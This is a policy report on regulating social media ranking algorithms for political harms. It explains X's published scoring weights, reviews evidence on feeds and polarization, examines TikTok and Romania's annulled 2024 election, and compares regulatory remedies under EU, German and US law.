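# Regulating Social Media Ranking Algorithms for Political Harms: Options, Obstacles and the Evidence Needed

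## How feeds rank posts and which political harms are blamed on them

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) carry far more posts than anyone could read, so each platform runs software that selects and orders posts for each user. Engineers call this software a recommender system, and politicians usually call it a ranking algorithm. Governments have begun to consider whether to force companies to change it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and industry veterans for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms that legislators in 35 US states introduced in 2023 and 2024. Many of those bills concern children. Others respond to the worry that the order of posts changes what citizens know, whom they dislike and how they vote.

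Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. They do this because platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer. TikTok, for instance, mainly optimizes for time spent and whether users come back. Platforms can also rank posts on other signals, such as answers to a survey question about whether a post was worth the user's time, or a score for how toxic it is, and many combine some of these with engagement.

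### From millions of posts to one feed

X's ranking process is the easiest to follow because on 13 August 2026 the platform published the working code of its main feed, "For You", and the numbers it uses for scoring. The fullest account of that release is *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), which is in Russian.

Each time a user refreshes the feed, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't follow. To find the second group, it searches millions of posts for ones that suit the user's past behaviour. On X, roughly half of the candidates come from each group, according to Moehring and colleagues. Before scoring the candidates, X removes duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

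A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in many different ways, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, copying its link, following its author, lingering on it or reporting it. For Twitter's 2023 system, engineers built hundreds of inputs to these estimates by hand, such as whether a post had an image. According to *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a report by the German technology site heise on X's January 2026 code, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) now makes these estimates from the user's history instead. The company still picks which reactions the model predicts. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said that X was building models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

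Next the system turns the predictions into one number per post. It multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a ranking model predicts that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking a councillor's photograph of a reopened bridge and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For a jab at the other party's voters, it predicts a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the jab scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so the jab ranks higher. If likes and replies are both worth 1, the same predictions put the photograph ahead by 0.11 to 0.09. The jab ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes, and the people who run the platform decide how much a reply is worth.

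The ratio of 1 to 10 is X's own, as of August 2026:

| Predicted reaction | X's weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Click a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
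| Report the post | −234 |

Negative weights can reverse the ranking. With X's numbers, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27. If the model also predicts a 0.5 per cent chance that the user will tap "not interested" on B, B's score falls by 0.216 to 0.054, below A's.

Some people who read the code took the table to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and the next day X added a note to correct them. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of an action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports would hardly affect the score if their weight were small. The weight of 20 for a copied link needs the same caution. Hutchinson (2026), summarising a Business Insider analysis in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, described the system as built mainly to drive shares. That may be right, but a large weight on a rare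 action can add less to a typical score than a small weight on a common one, so it is impossible to tell from the weights without the predicted chances.

Companies also change the weights often. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as 10 likes. The August weights have since changed too. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, reported weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested" in early December, in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick also found a new label in the code that removes the points for predicted replies from posts that solicit replies, but could not confirm that X had switched it on. These findings are one person's reading and would need to be checked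 against the code before being relied on.

A regulator who examined only X's scoring weights would miss its later adjustments and its safety labels. After scoring posts, X halves the score of each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also spreads similar posts apart and boosts some small, new accounts. Safety labels act separately from the score. A post labelled as probable spam can stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from other users' feeds, and one label for breaches of X's civic integrity rules can confine a post to its author's own page.

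Outsiders cannot yet confirm that X runs the code it has published. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called an earlier release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release supplied the missing weights, and no other major network publishes as much.

### Why the order matters

Ranking would matter little if people gave every post in their feeds equal attention. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 585 American Reddit users. Participants looked at screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, each showing ten posts, and had two minutes to pick one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts, so that a given post stood first for some people and eighth for others. Chance decided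 who saw which order, which spread different kinds of people evenly across the orders, so a clear difference in their choices must come from the order.

A post in places six to ten had about 40 per cent lower odds of selection than the same post at the top. Only 27 participants, or 4.6 per cent, said that position had influenced them. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be. The experiment therefore suggests that rank affects attention, but it does not support the idea that a high rank makes a post more believable. It probably understates how much a low rank reduces a post's chance of selection, since a real feed is far longer than ten posts and a post in three-hundredth place may never appear on screen.

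The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predictions or weights. Moving someone from "For You" to a chronological feed changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from, so comparing the two feeds cannot by itself show which change caused an effect. A chronological feed is not neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often. Moehring and colleagues say it therefore rewards spam-like behaviour. It is also impossible on a service where users do not follow accounts. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false one, because designers could build many other kinds.

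### Four political harms

Critics most often blame ranking for hostility between political camps, bias in the views people see and come to hold, manipulation by hidden networks of accounts, and the crowding out of reliable news.

Feeds are blamed for hostility because people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts they love, and a formula that adds points for any predicted reply promotes both. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The feared result is affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing camp compared with liking for one's own. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave the platforms' side in 2018, when he wrote that people naturally engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards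 that they disliked them. Moehring and colleagues dispute that this pattern is natural, because ranking decides which posts people get to react to and influences what creators make. If people are drawn to such posts regardless of the feed, a new formula will do less than its supporters hope.

The complaint that feeds tilt politically combines two claims, that they show users more posts from one side and that this changes users' opinions, and each needs its own evidence. *Algorithms and Democracy* (Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, reports a test with 24 artificial accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X in three countries. Of the posts that researchers could place politically, 58 per cent were right-wing and 26 per cent left-wing, although in Romania most were centrist, many of them from the government. These counts don't show whether ranking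 caused the imbalance, because right-wing users may simply post more. *Social sciences* (2026), a Nature Asia press release, describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users which suggests that switching on "For You" moves people's views in a conservative direction and that the shift persists after they return to the chronological feed.

In manipulation by hidden networks, the culprit is a government, party or business that runs many accounts posing as unconnected people to exploit the ranking system. If the system's predictions learn from reactions, anyone who can manufacture reactions can try to use them to gain reach. X's code has some defences. A reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction counts only if the post reached that person through the home feed, which weakens mass-reporting campaigns organised in group chats. The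 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned in 2023 that people could use the published formula to game the system. A chronological feed would cut off this route to strangers, but a network that already had followers could fill their feeds by posting constantly.

Räsänen and colleagues describe social media as young Europeans' main source of political information, at a time when newspapers and broadcasters are losing their role as gatekeepers. Critics say engagement-based ranking fills feeds with whatever provokes a reaction, leaving less room for reporting that takes effort to read. In X's table, a predicted click on an outside link has a weight of 0.2 and a predicted reply has a weight of 5. This appears to support the criticism, but clicks may well be more common than replies, which would make the gap in points smaller than the gap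 in weights. The Sitra study also complicates the claim that feeds are full of lies, since it found that outright misinformation was fairly rare and that 67 per cent of the posts were opinion that nobody could check.

### Who has the power to act

In the European Union, the European Commission supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users under a 2022 law called the Digital Services Act. Each member state also has a regulator that oversees smaller services based there and approves researchers who want platform data. The EU's courts can overturn the Commission's decisions. In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which focuses on illegal content and children and so affects politics mainly where a crime such as foreign interference is involved. The United States has no regulator with a comparable mandate. Congress can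 pass national laws, states pass their own, and state attorneys general sue platforms. Governors signed more than a dozen of the state bills from 2023 and 2024, and opponents challenged many of these in court. Judges therefore have an unusually large say, especially on whether the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, covers how a company orders its feed.

### Three terms for reading the evidence

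Some studies measure political hostility with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Studies of affective polarization test whether a different feed narrows or widens that gap.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 degrees, a change of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD, which counts as a small effect.

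The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they comply. Suppose a study assigns 1,000 users to a chronological feed and only 600 switch. Analyzing only those 600 would undo the benefit of random assignment, because they may be calmer or less attached to the app than the others. Researchers therefore average over all 1,000. If the feed warmed the 600 to their opponents by 3 degrees and did not affect the other 400, the intention-to-treat effect is 1.8 degrees. This effect is a reasonable first guess for a rule that made platforms offer a chronological feed, which many users would ignore. It would be too low for a rule that imposed the feed on everyone, as long as the people who refused to switch would have reacted like those who agreed.

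## Stating the harm as a claim that can be tested

Nobody can test the complaint that "the algorithm damages democracy" because it doesn't specify which part of the algorithm is at fault, what the critic would replace it with or what counts as damage. A regulator can make it testable by specifying which ranking feature, compared with what, changes which outcome, for whom and by how much. For hostility between political camps, the claim might be that awarding points for predicted replies makes adult X users in Germany rate supporters of their least-liked party at least 2 degrees colder on a feeling thermometer after three months than if the same posts were ranked without those points.

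A claim that names the ranking feature causing the harm makes clear what a regulator's order would change. If the cause is the weight on replies, the regulator can order a change to that one number. Evidence from replacing the whole feed with a chronological one would not support such a narrow order.

The comparison matters because a ranking can favour a post only relative to some other ranking. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch House of Representatives, defines amplification as a change in how content spreads under one algorithm compared with an alternative, while users behave the same way. By that definition, a feed can both amplify and suppress the same post, depending on the alternative. An angry post may reach more people under X's formula than in a chronological feed, yet fewer than it would if X dropped its penalty for predicted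 reports. Because the definition assumes users behave the same way, it excludes changes in what creators write once they learn that a formula rewards replies.

A critic who names "polarization" as the harm has not specified an outcome, because the term covers several. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the distance between ordinary citizens of opposing camps from people's feelings about parties and politicians. Citizens often dislike opposing politicians more than opposing voters, and a survey that asks only about "the Democrats" does not show which group respondents have in mind.

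An average can also hide how harm is distributed among users. A mean shift of 0.1 degrees could result from everyone moving by 0.1, or from one user in a hundred moving by 10. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, an essay in the Southern California Law Review, therefore separates the claim that platforms worsen the beliefs of the general public from the claim that they radicalise a few people at the margins. A survey of typical users could show that a platform had not misled the public and still miss a few hundred people whom its feed had drawn towards violence.

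The regulator should decide how large an effect must be to justify a rule before seeing any results, because a platform that tests a change on tens of millions of users will detect differences too small to matter. The threshold depends on the remedy. A smaller effect can justify a rule that gives users an off switch than one that dictates everyone's feed.

### From the feed to the institutions

A ranking can damage democracy only through a chain of effects. It changes what people see, which changes what they believe or feel, which changes how they act, and enough people acting differently changes how elections, parliaments or courts work. The effect tends to shrink at each step. Suppose a new ranking formula makes users 2 degrees warmer towards their political opponents, and each degree lowers by 0.1 percentage points the share who would back a candidate who ignores court rulings. The formula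 then lowers that share by only 0.2 points.

The evidence is strongest at the start of the chain, where the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues showed that position alone changes what people pick. Further along, the broadest survey is *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022). It covers 496 articles, found by searching for studies up to September 2021, and includes 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most studied political outcomes. Heavier use was mostly associated with more political participation and knowledge, but also with lower trust in institutions, more polarization, more support for populists and more exposure to misinformation. Most of the benefits appeared in autocracies and emerging democracies, while the harms were more pronounced in established democracies.

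Only 24 of the articles could separate cause from correlation, and their findings mostly agreed. In one experiment, seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarization, while in another, two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarization. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only in places where nationalist sentiment was already present. One of the reviewers, Stephan Lewandowsky, concluded that social media use in mature democracies increases polarization and reduces trust, according to the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*.

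Even if Lewandowsky is right, the review cannot show that a ranking algorithm caused the harm. The studies examined use of the internet or social media as a whole, so the polarization could come from the ranking, arguments with strangers, campaign advertising or watching less television news. The reviewers also found few null results for some outcomes. They asked researchers for unpublished work but received none that met their criteria, so they could not tell whether effects really are that common or whether studies that find no effect go unpublished.

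### Whether hostility damages democracy

Much of the case against engagement-based ranking concerns political hostility, so a regulator needs to know how that hostility affects democracy. The Polarization Research Lab's *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* summarises three survey experiments with 8,385 Americans, in which Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested whether reducing hostility between parties also reduces anti-democratic attitudes. Some participants described a friend from the other party, some learned that they had misjudged what the other party's voters wanted, and others watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain. A comparison group watched a video about the history of neckties.

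The treatments made people feel roughly 2 to 4 degrees warmer towards the other side, and people mostly treated its supporters better in games with real choices about money. The treatments did not reduce support for anti-democratic candidates, for redrawing districts to suppress the other party's votes, or for political violence.

A shift of 2 to 4 degrees may be too small to change deeper commitments. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* partly answers that objection with five experiments on 12,341 participants. The experiments shifted hostility by as much as it had changed over three decades, but found effects only on general questions about personal relations and none on many political outcomes. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* offers a possible reason. After talking to a supporter of the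 other party, people felt warmer towards its voters but not its politicians. All these treatments were brief, though, and years of daily scrolling might have different effects.

Other researchers regard hostility as a threat to democracy. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* summarizes their evidence that hostile people are less willing to compromise with the other camp, more tolerant of rule-breaking by their own candidates and more likely to support political violence. Most such findings are correlations, and fear of what the other side would do in power could cause both the hostility and the tolerance of rule-breaking.

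The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* presents the best experimental support for this view, a survey of about 18,000 people in nine countries. The researchers asked some of them to write down what supporters of their favourite and least-liked parties have in common. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the exercise warmed feelings and strengthened support for basic democratic rights, such as the opposing party's right to stand in elections. It had no such effect in the United States, and in Italy some results were the opposite. Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may have grown too high for an experiment to reduce. But Voelkel's treatments did reduce it there, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

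A regulator has a stronger case for calling hostility a harm in its own right, since people in the nine-country study who felt warmer toward opponents were also less inclined to shun them or approve of discrimination against them. An American order meant to protect elections or courts would need evidence about support for democratic rules, because a better thermometer score is not a proxy for that support. In Germany or Poland the score is a somewhat better proxy. *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America* finds little evidence of a direct link but concludes that hostility has probably made American democracy harder to run.

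### When a change of opinion counts as a harm

A shift in political views is not a harm just because it is large, since changing people's minds is a normal part of politics. In the experiment on X users described earlier, "For You" appeared to move people's views in a conservative direction, and whether someone welcomes that may depend on their own politics. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had to judge which effects were harmful to summarise their evidence. They counted growing support for populist parties as detrimental to democracy, but declined to classify falling trust in government under authoritarian regimes, where it may be a step towards freedom. Scholars can make such choices openly and let readers disagree, but a regulator who ordered a platform to undo a gain for populist parties would be taking a side in the next election.

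A regulator can ask how the influence works instead of whom it helps. Ex and colleagues classify foreign influence as interference when it is coercive, covert, deceptive or corrupting. A thousand fake accounts promoting an opinion mislead people about how popular it is, whichever party holds it. The regulator can check a draft claim by swapping the parties' names and asking whether the conduct would still look wrong.

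Owner bias is harder to classify. Suppose a platform's owner tells engineers to raise the score of posts that favour one party. Newspaper owners have long promoted their politics, and democracies generally let them. The argument for treating platforms differently is largely that their bias is hidden. Anyone can see a newspaper's slant on its front page, but each platform user sees a different feed and has no version without the bias to compare it with. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* describes a further moral objection, which doesn't depend on proving that anyone changed their mind. The objection is that platforms have so much more power than their users that the relationship invites manipulation, and that it can amount to domination where a few owners control most sources of information.

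Free-speech critics reply that choosing what to promote is a form of expression, and that a government with the power to correct "bias" could use it against platforms that carry its opponents. If owners conceal deliberate boosts, that is a good reason to require disclosure but a weaker reason to ban the boosts.

The objection a regulator chooses also determines how much of the causal chain it must prove. A regulator that objects to a hidden boost has to show that the boost existed and changed what people saw, while one that objects to damaged institutions has to prove every link from the ranking algorithm to the damage.

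Ministers have a conflict of interest in judging whether a feed is unfair, because they are usually candidates in the next election. It would be safer for parliament to define the illegitimate methods in advance and in general terms, for a body independent of the government to apply those definitions, and for a court to review the result.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania had to face these questions during its 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a fringe independent nationalist, won the first round on 24 November, and the Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that alleged manipulation of TikTok in Georgescu's favour, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election,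 two days before the run-off and when Romanians abroad were already voting.

International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) lists breaches of campaign finance rules and unequal opportunities for candidates among the court's reasons. The ruling rested on Romanian electoral law, so the court did not have to decide whether TikTok had broken the DSA. According to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), the intelligence reports pointed to Russia without naming it. It adds that commentators challenged the ruling's legality because the court had reversed its own decision of four days earlier.

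The European Commission moved quickly at first, asking TikTok for information on 29 November, ordering it to preserve data on 5 December and opening formal proceedings on 17 December. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes the suspected breach as a failure to properly assess and reduce risks to election integrity. According to Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, the inquiry focuses mainly on whether TikTok guarded its recommender system against coordinated or automated manipulation, and on how it handled political advertising and paid political content.

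In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its pace "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026, in Romanian) reports that the case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of information and was not trying to decide who should win elections. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its global turnover. On 6 November the Commission issued a preliminary finding, a formal but provisional view that a platform has broken the law, against TikTok's "For You" feed. That finding concerns repeated exposure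 to content that may harm mental health, not the Romanian election, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

### Fake accounts, hidden payments or the ranking itself

Coordinated fake accounts, undisclosed payments and TikTok's own ranking could each have spread Georgescu's videos to millions of people, and each needs a different remedy.

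Solid evidence shows that fake accounts were active. TikTok reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. It also reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and a political party, AUR. Romania Insider dates that activity to December, after the first round, so it may be weak evidence about the vote of 24 November. Investigators can identify such networks from login records and the timing of posts. The remedy is to remove the accounts and cancel the effect of their reactions, which doesn't require changing the ranking formula.

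Volunteers are a harder case because they are real people and coordinating them is not necessarily illegal. Albert describes a Telegram operation that sent campaign material to thousands of volunteers and told them to personalise it before posting, which helped the posts get past spam filters.

Hidden payments can be traced through bank records and contracts. The declassified reports alleged that Bogdan Peșchir, who owns an IT company, spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok, and there is evidence that paid influencers evaded the platform's ban on political advertising. The influencers and their audiences were real, so deleting fake accounts would not have affected them, and a chronological feed would still have shown the videos to their followers. The remedies are labels on paid posts, enforcement of the advertising ban and campaign finance penalties for whoever paid.

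Evidence about the ranking itself is thinner. The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over Elena Lasconi, the rival candidate. Albert notes that the test left open how much of the gap came from malign actors and how much from ordinary users' behaviour. To separate them, TikTok would have to replay its November feeds from its own records, changing one thing at a time. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

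| Replay | Views of the candidate's videos |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 100 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 60 million |
| Ranking that ignores reactions | 50 million |
| Both changes | 45 million |

Removing the fake accounts prevents 40 million views and changing the ranking prevents 50 million, but doing both prevents only 55 million. The fake accounts generate 5 million views directly and another 35 million by manipulating the ranking, and either remedy prevents those 35 million. Once the accounts are removed, changing the ranking prevents only 15 million more views, which came from the reactions of real people. A regulator who wanted to prevent those too would need a reason other than deception, and would again face the question of whether a popular candidate's reach is a harm.

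No replay could show how many views led to votes. Albert concludes that nobody can know whether stronger measures would have changed the result. The Commission can finish its case without knowing this, because it is investigating whether TikTok managed the risk diligently.

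## Rules that would change the ranking itself

Deleting fake accounts and labelling paid posts would address much of what investigators alleged in Romania without touching TikTok's ranking formula. Other rules would change the formula, or take control of it away from the platform. *Can platforms' algorithms be regulated effectively, or at least practically?* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that by December 2025 regulators were shifting their attention from harmful posts to design choices, particularly engagement-driven algorithms. Legislators wrote most of these rules to protect children, consumers or publishers, so a regulator worried about political harms has to check whether a rule would address them.

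### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires every very large online platform to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling, as defined in EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to assess someone's traits, such as their interests or behaviour. Under Article 27, users must be able to switch versions at any time from the part of the screen where the ranked posts appear. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023.

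A rule requiring platforms to offer a non-personalised feed is attractive because the government wouldn't have to review any posts. The company could keep its own feed, and users who distrust it could switch. But the rule would still allow ranking by engagement. A platform could comply by showing everyone who switches the same list of the country's most-liked posts, which might be as angry as the feed it replaced.

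Platforms have in practice offered chronological feeds or feeds of trending posts as alternatives to engagement-based ranking. Szymielewicz, writing for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, judges these feeds either irrelevant to the user or very low in quality. Moehring and colleagues say that few people use them, and warn that when users try a poor alternative and go back, the company can cite their return as proof that people prefer engagement-based ranking. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its alternative easier to reach and to keep selected, but that does not improve the feed itself.

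Making the unprofiled feed the default would reach people who never open their settings. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that come close to this for children by limiting the personal data that can be used to recommend content to them. The case against doing it for everyone is that personalisation is useful. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which it raised satisfaction and made good posts easier to find, and they note that rankings based on better measures than clicks often need personalisation too.

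Withrow and Weissmann (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, make the same complaint about the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 US Senate bill that never became law. They argue that it would have forced services such as the hiking app AllTrails to offer a version that was "useless by default", unable to suggest nearby trails. The example is weaker than it looks because the bill let services use data that people had explicitly provided for the purpose, so a hiker could have typed in a location. The problem is more serious on a video service whose users follow few accounts, because a feed without profiling would have to rank videos mainly by general popularity.

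The EU is again considering whether to give users an option or change the default. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law with nearly twenty new duties for digital services (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to take positions when the Commission published it. The proposal targets compulsive use, so any effect on politics would be a by-product.

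### Ranking for what users want on reflection

*Better Feeds*, the guide by Moehring and colleagues, would keep personalisation but change what the ranking formula optimises for. It argues that clicks and pauses are poor evidence of what people want, and compares a feed to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps although the guest is trying to eat better. It says platforms should instead optimise for long-term user value, meaning what users would choose after some thought. The guide treats the preferences people state in their settings as the best evidence of this value. Where those are missing, a platform can look at whom users chose to follow, or survey some users and predict the answers of the rest.

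The proposals are weaker for the United States because the First Amendment limits what legislators there can order. Platforms would have to offer American adults a feed built for long-term value and make it the default for minors. In other countries, it would be the default for everyone. A platform that did not know what served minors in the long run would have to give them an unpersonalised feed.

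To keep them honest, platforms would also have to publish the data that goes into the ranking, the rough size of each weight, and the targets by which managers judge the engineering teams. For each weight, they would give only the quarter of the range it falls in, since raw numbers are hard to interpret and may be trade secrets. The targets matter because a team judged on minutes of use will build a feed that maximises them, whatever the company says publicly.

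Platforms would also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old system while everyone else gets the year's changes. The holdout would last at least twelve months, because a change that makes people happier over a year can look like a failure in its first weeks, when they spend less time on the app. Platforms would then publish how many people in each group still used the service, how satisfied they were, and how they fared on measures such as well-being and conflict. An outside auditor would check the comparison, since a company could make its new system look good by neglecting the old one.

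Critics can fairly object that "long-term value" is vague and that each company would define it to suit itself. A platform might count users who never leave as satisfied when they are hooked. Moehring and colleagues answer that regulators can run their own surveys across platforms, as those in Britain and Australia already do, and compare the results with what companies report. High levels of regret would show that a company had defined the term in its own favor.

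A feed that a user wants on reflection may still cause political harm to others. A committed partisan might calmly choose a feed full of attacks on the other party, and a platform that supplied it would be doing what *Better Feeds* asks. The guide partly covers this gap by advising countries outside the US to require platforms to measure harms to groups of people, for example by tracking engagement with posts that are toxic towards opponents. The holdout also needs adjusting, because it compares this year's feed with last year's, which shows little about the effects of engagement-based ranking if both feeds use it. A regulator would need a group of users whose feeds are ranked by a different formula, like the group Twitter kept for years without a personalised feed.

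A blunter rule would limit the signals that a platform may use. If a law banned points for predicted replies, the councillor's photograph in the earlier example would rank above the jab at the other party's voters, by 0.10 to 0.04. But the platform could then award one point for lingering on a post. If the predicted chance of lingering were 0.15 for the photograph and 0.30 for the jab, the jab would again rank higher, by 0.34 to 0.25. X's work on predicting reading time shows how readily a company can turn to another signal. A ban on one signal is therefore easy to get round, though it is easy to check. A duty to serve users' long-term interests would be hard to evade by swapping signals, but compliance would be hard to check.

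Minnesota settled for disclosure in a 2024 law that requires platforms to reveal how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and to report every product experiment on more than 1,000 users.

### Moving whole classes of post up or down

Platforms already promote and demote certain kinds of posts when it suits them. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared 63 emergency measures, some of which demoted probable hate speech and posts with keywords about voter fraud. Szymielewicz concludes that companies can change their feeds quickly, and that outsiders still know very little about what Facebook changed or whether it worked.

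In the EU, the closest legal basis is the duty to reduce systemic risks, which can include adapting the recommender system. The Commission's March 2024 election guidelines suggest, for example, reducing the visibility of posts that fact-checkers have found false or that come from accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation. These are recommendations, so a platform may choose other ways to reduce the risks.

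The best argument for demotion is that it targets the posts that cause harm and leaves the rest of the feed alone, but this works only if somebody can identify those posts. Most posts in the Finnish study were opinions that could not be fact-checked, so a rule against falsehoods would miss most political content. A rule against "divisive" opinion would cover more of it, but an official would then have to decide which opinions are unacceptably divisive. Promotion raises a similar problem. Szymielewicz suggests ranking credible news outlets higher on political topics, judging credibility by signs such as transparent ownership and editorial standards, but concedes that it is difficult to agree on fair criteria. A government that could certify outlets as credible could also refuse to certify its critics, so an independent body would have to do the certifying.

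Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides value, without needing to judge their content. Suppose a ranking model predicts that 40 per cent of one camp and 2 per cent of the other would like a partisan jab, while 15 per cent of each would like a photograph. If the camps are equal in size, the average is 21 per cent for the jab and 15 per cent for the photograph, so a feed that ranks by predicted likes puts the jab first. A bridging formula might multiply the two camps' shares, giving the jab 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 and the photograph 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which puts the photograph first.

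X already uses a version of bridging in Community Notes, its system for user-written corrections, which publishes a note only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Applied to a whole feed, bridging would hold back any cause that has so far persuaded only one side, as most reforms have at the start. It could also require a platform to infer its users' politics, which is sensitive information. Platforms could reduce the first problem by using bridging only for posts from strangers, so that people would still see everything from the accounts they follow. Experiments are needed to test whether bridging reduces hostility.

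### Equal treatment for publishers in Germany

Germany's states protect news sources from unfair ranking through their Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020. It applies to "media intermediaries", including search engines and social networks, that average more than a million monthly users in Germany. Section 93 requires them to explain the main criteria by which they select and order content. Section 94 bars those that strongly influence the visibility of journalism from discriminating against it. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder journalistic content. Usually only the affected publisher can complain to the state media authority, but the authority may act on its own in obvious cases.

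The treaty would apply if an owner told engineers to halve one newspaper's scores while claiming to rank by predicted reactions. It works well against this kind of hidden owner bias because an authority can prove the breach by comparing the company's conduct with its stated ranking method, without judging the newspaper's quality. It helps much less if the newspaper ranks low because few readers reply to careful reporting. The publisher would then have to show that engagement-based ranking unfairly hinders journalism, and the authority would have to decide how much visibility journalism deserves. The treaty does not protect candidates and ordinary users, who are not publishers.

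EU law also weakens the treaty. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian law, that a member state cannot impose general duties on online services established in another member state. The ruling covers Google, Meta and TikTok, which all have their EU headquarters in Ireland. A narrower protection has applied across the EU since August 2025. Under the European Media Freedom Act, very large platforms must warn recognised media outlets and give them 24 hours to reply before restricting their content for breaking platform rules.

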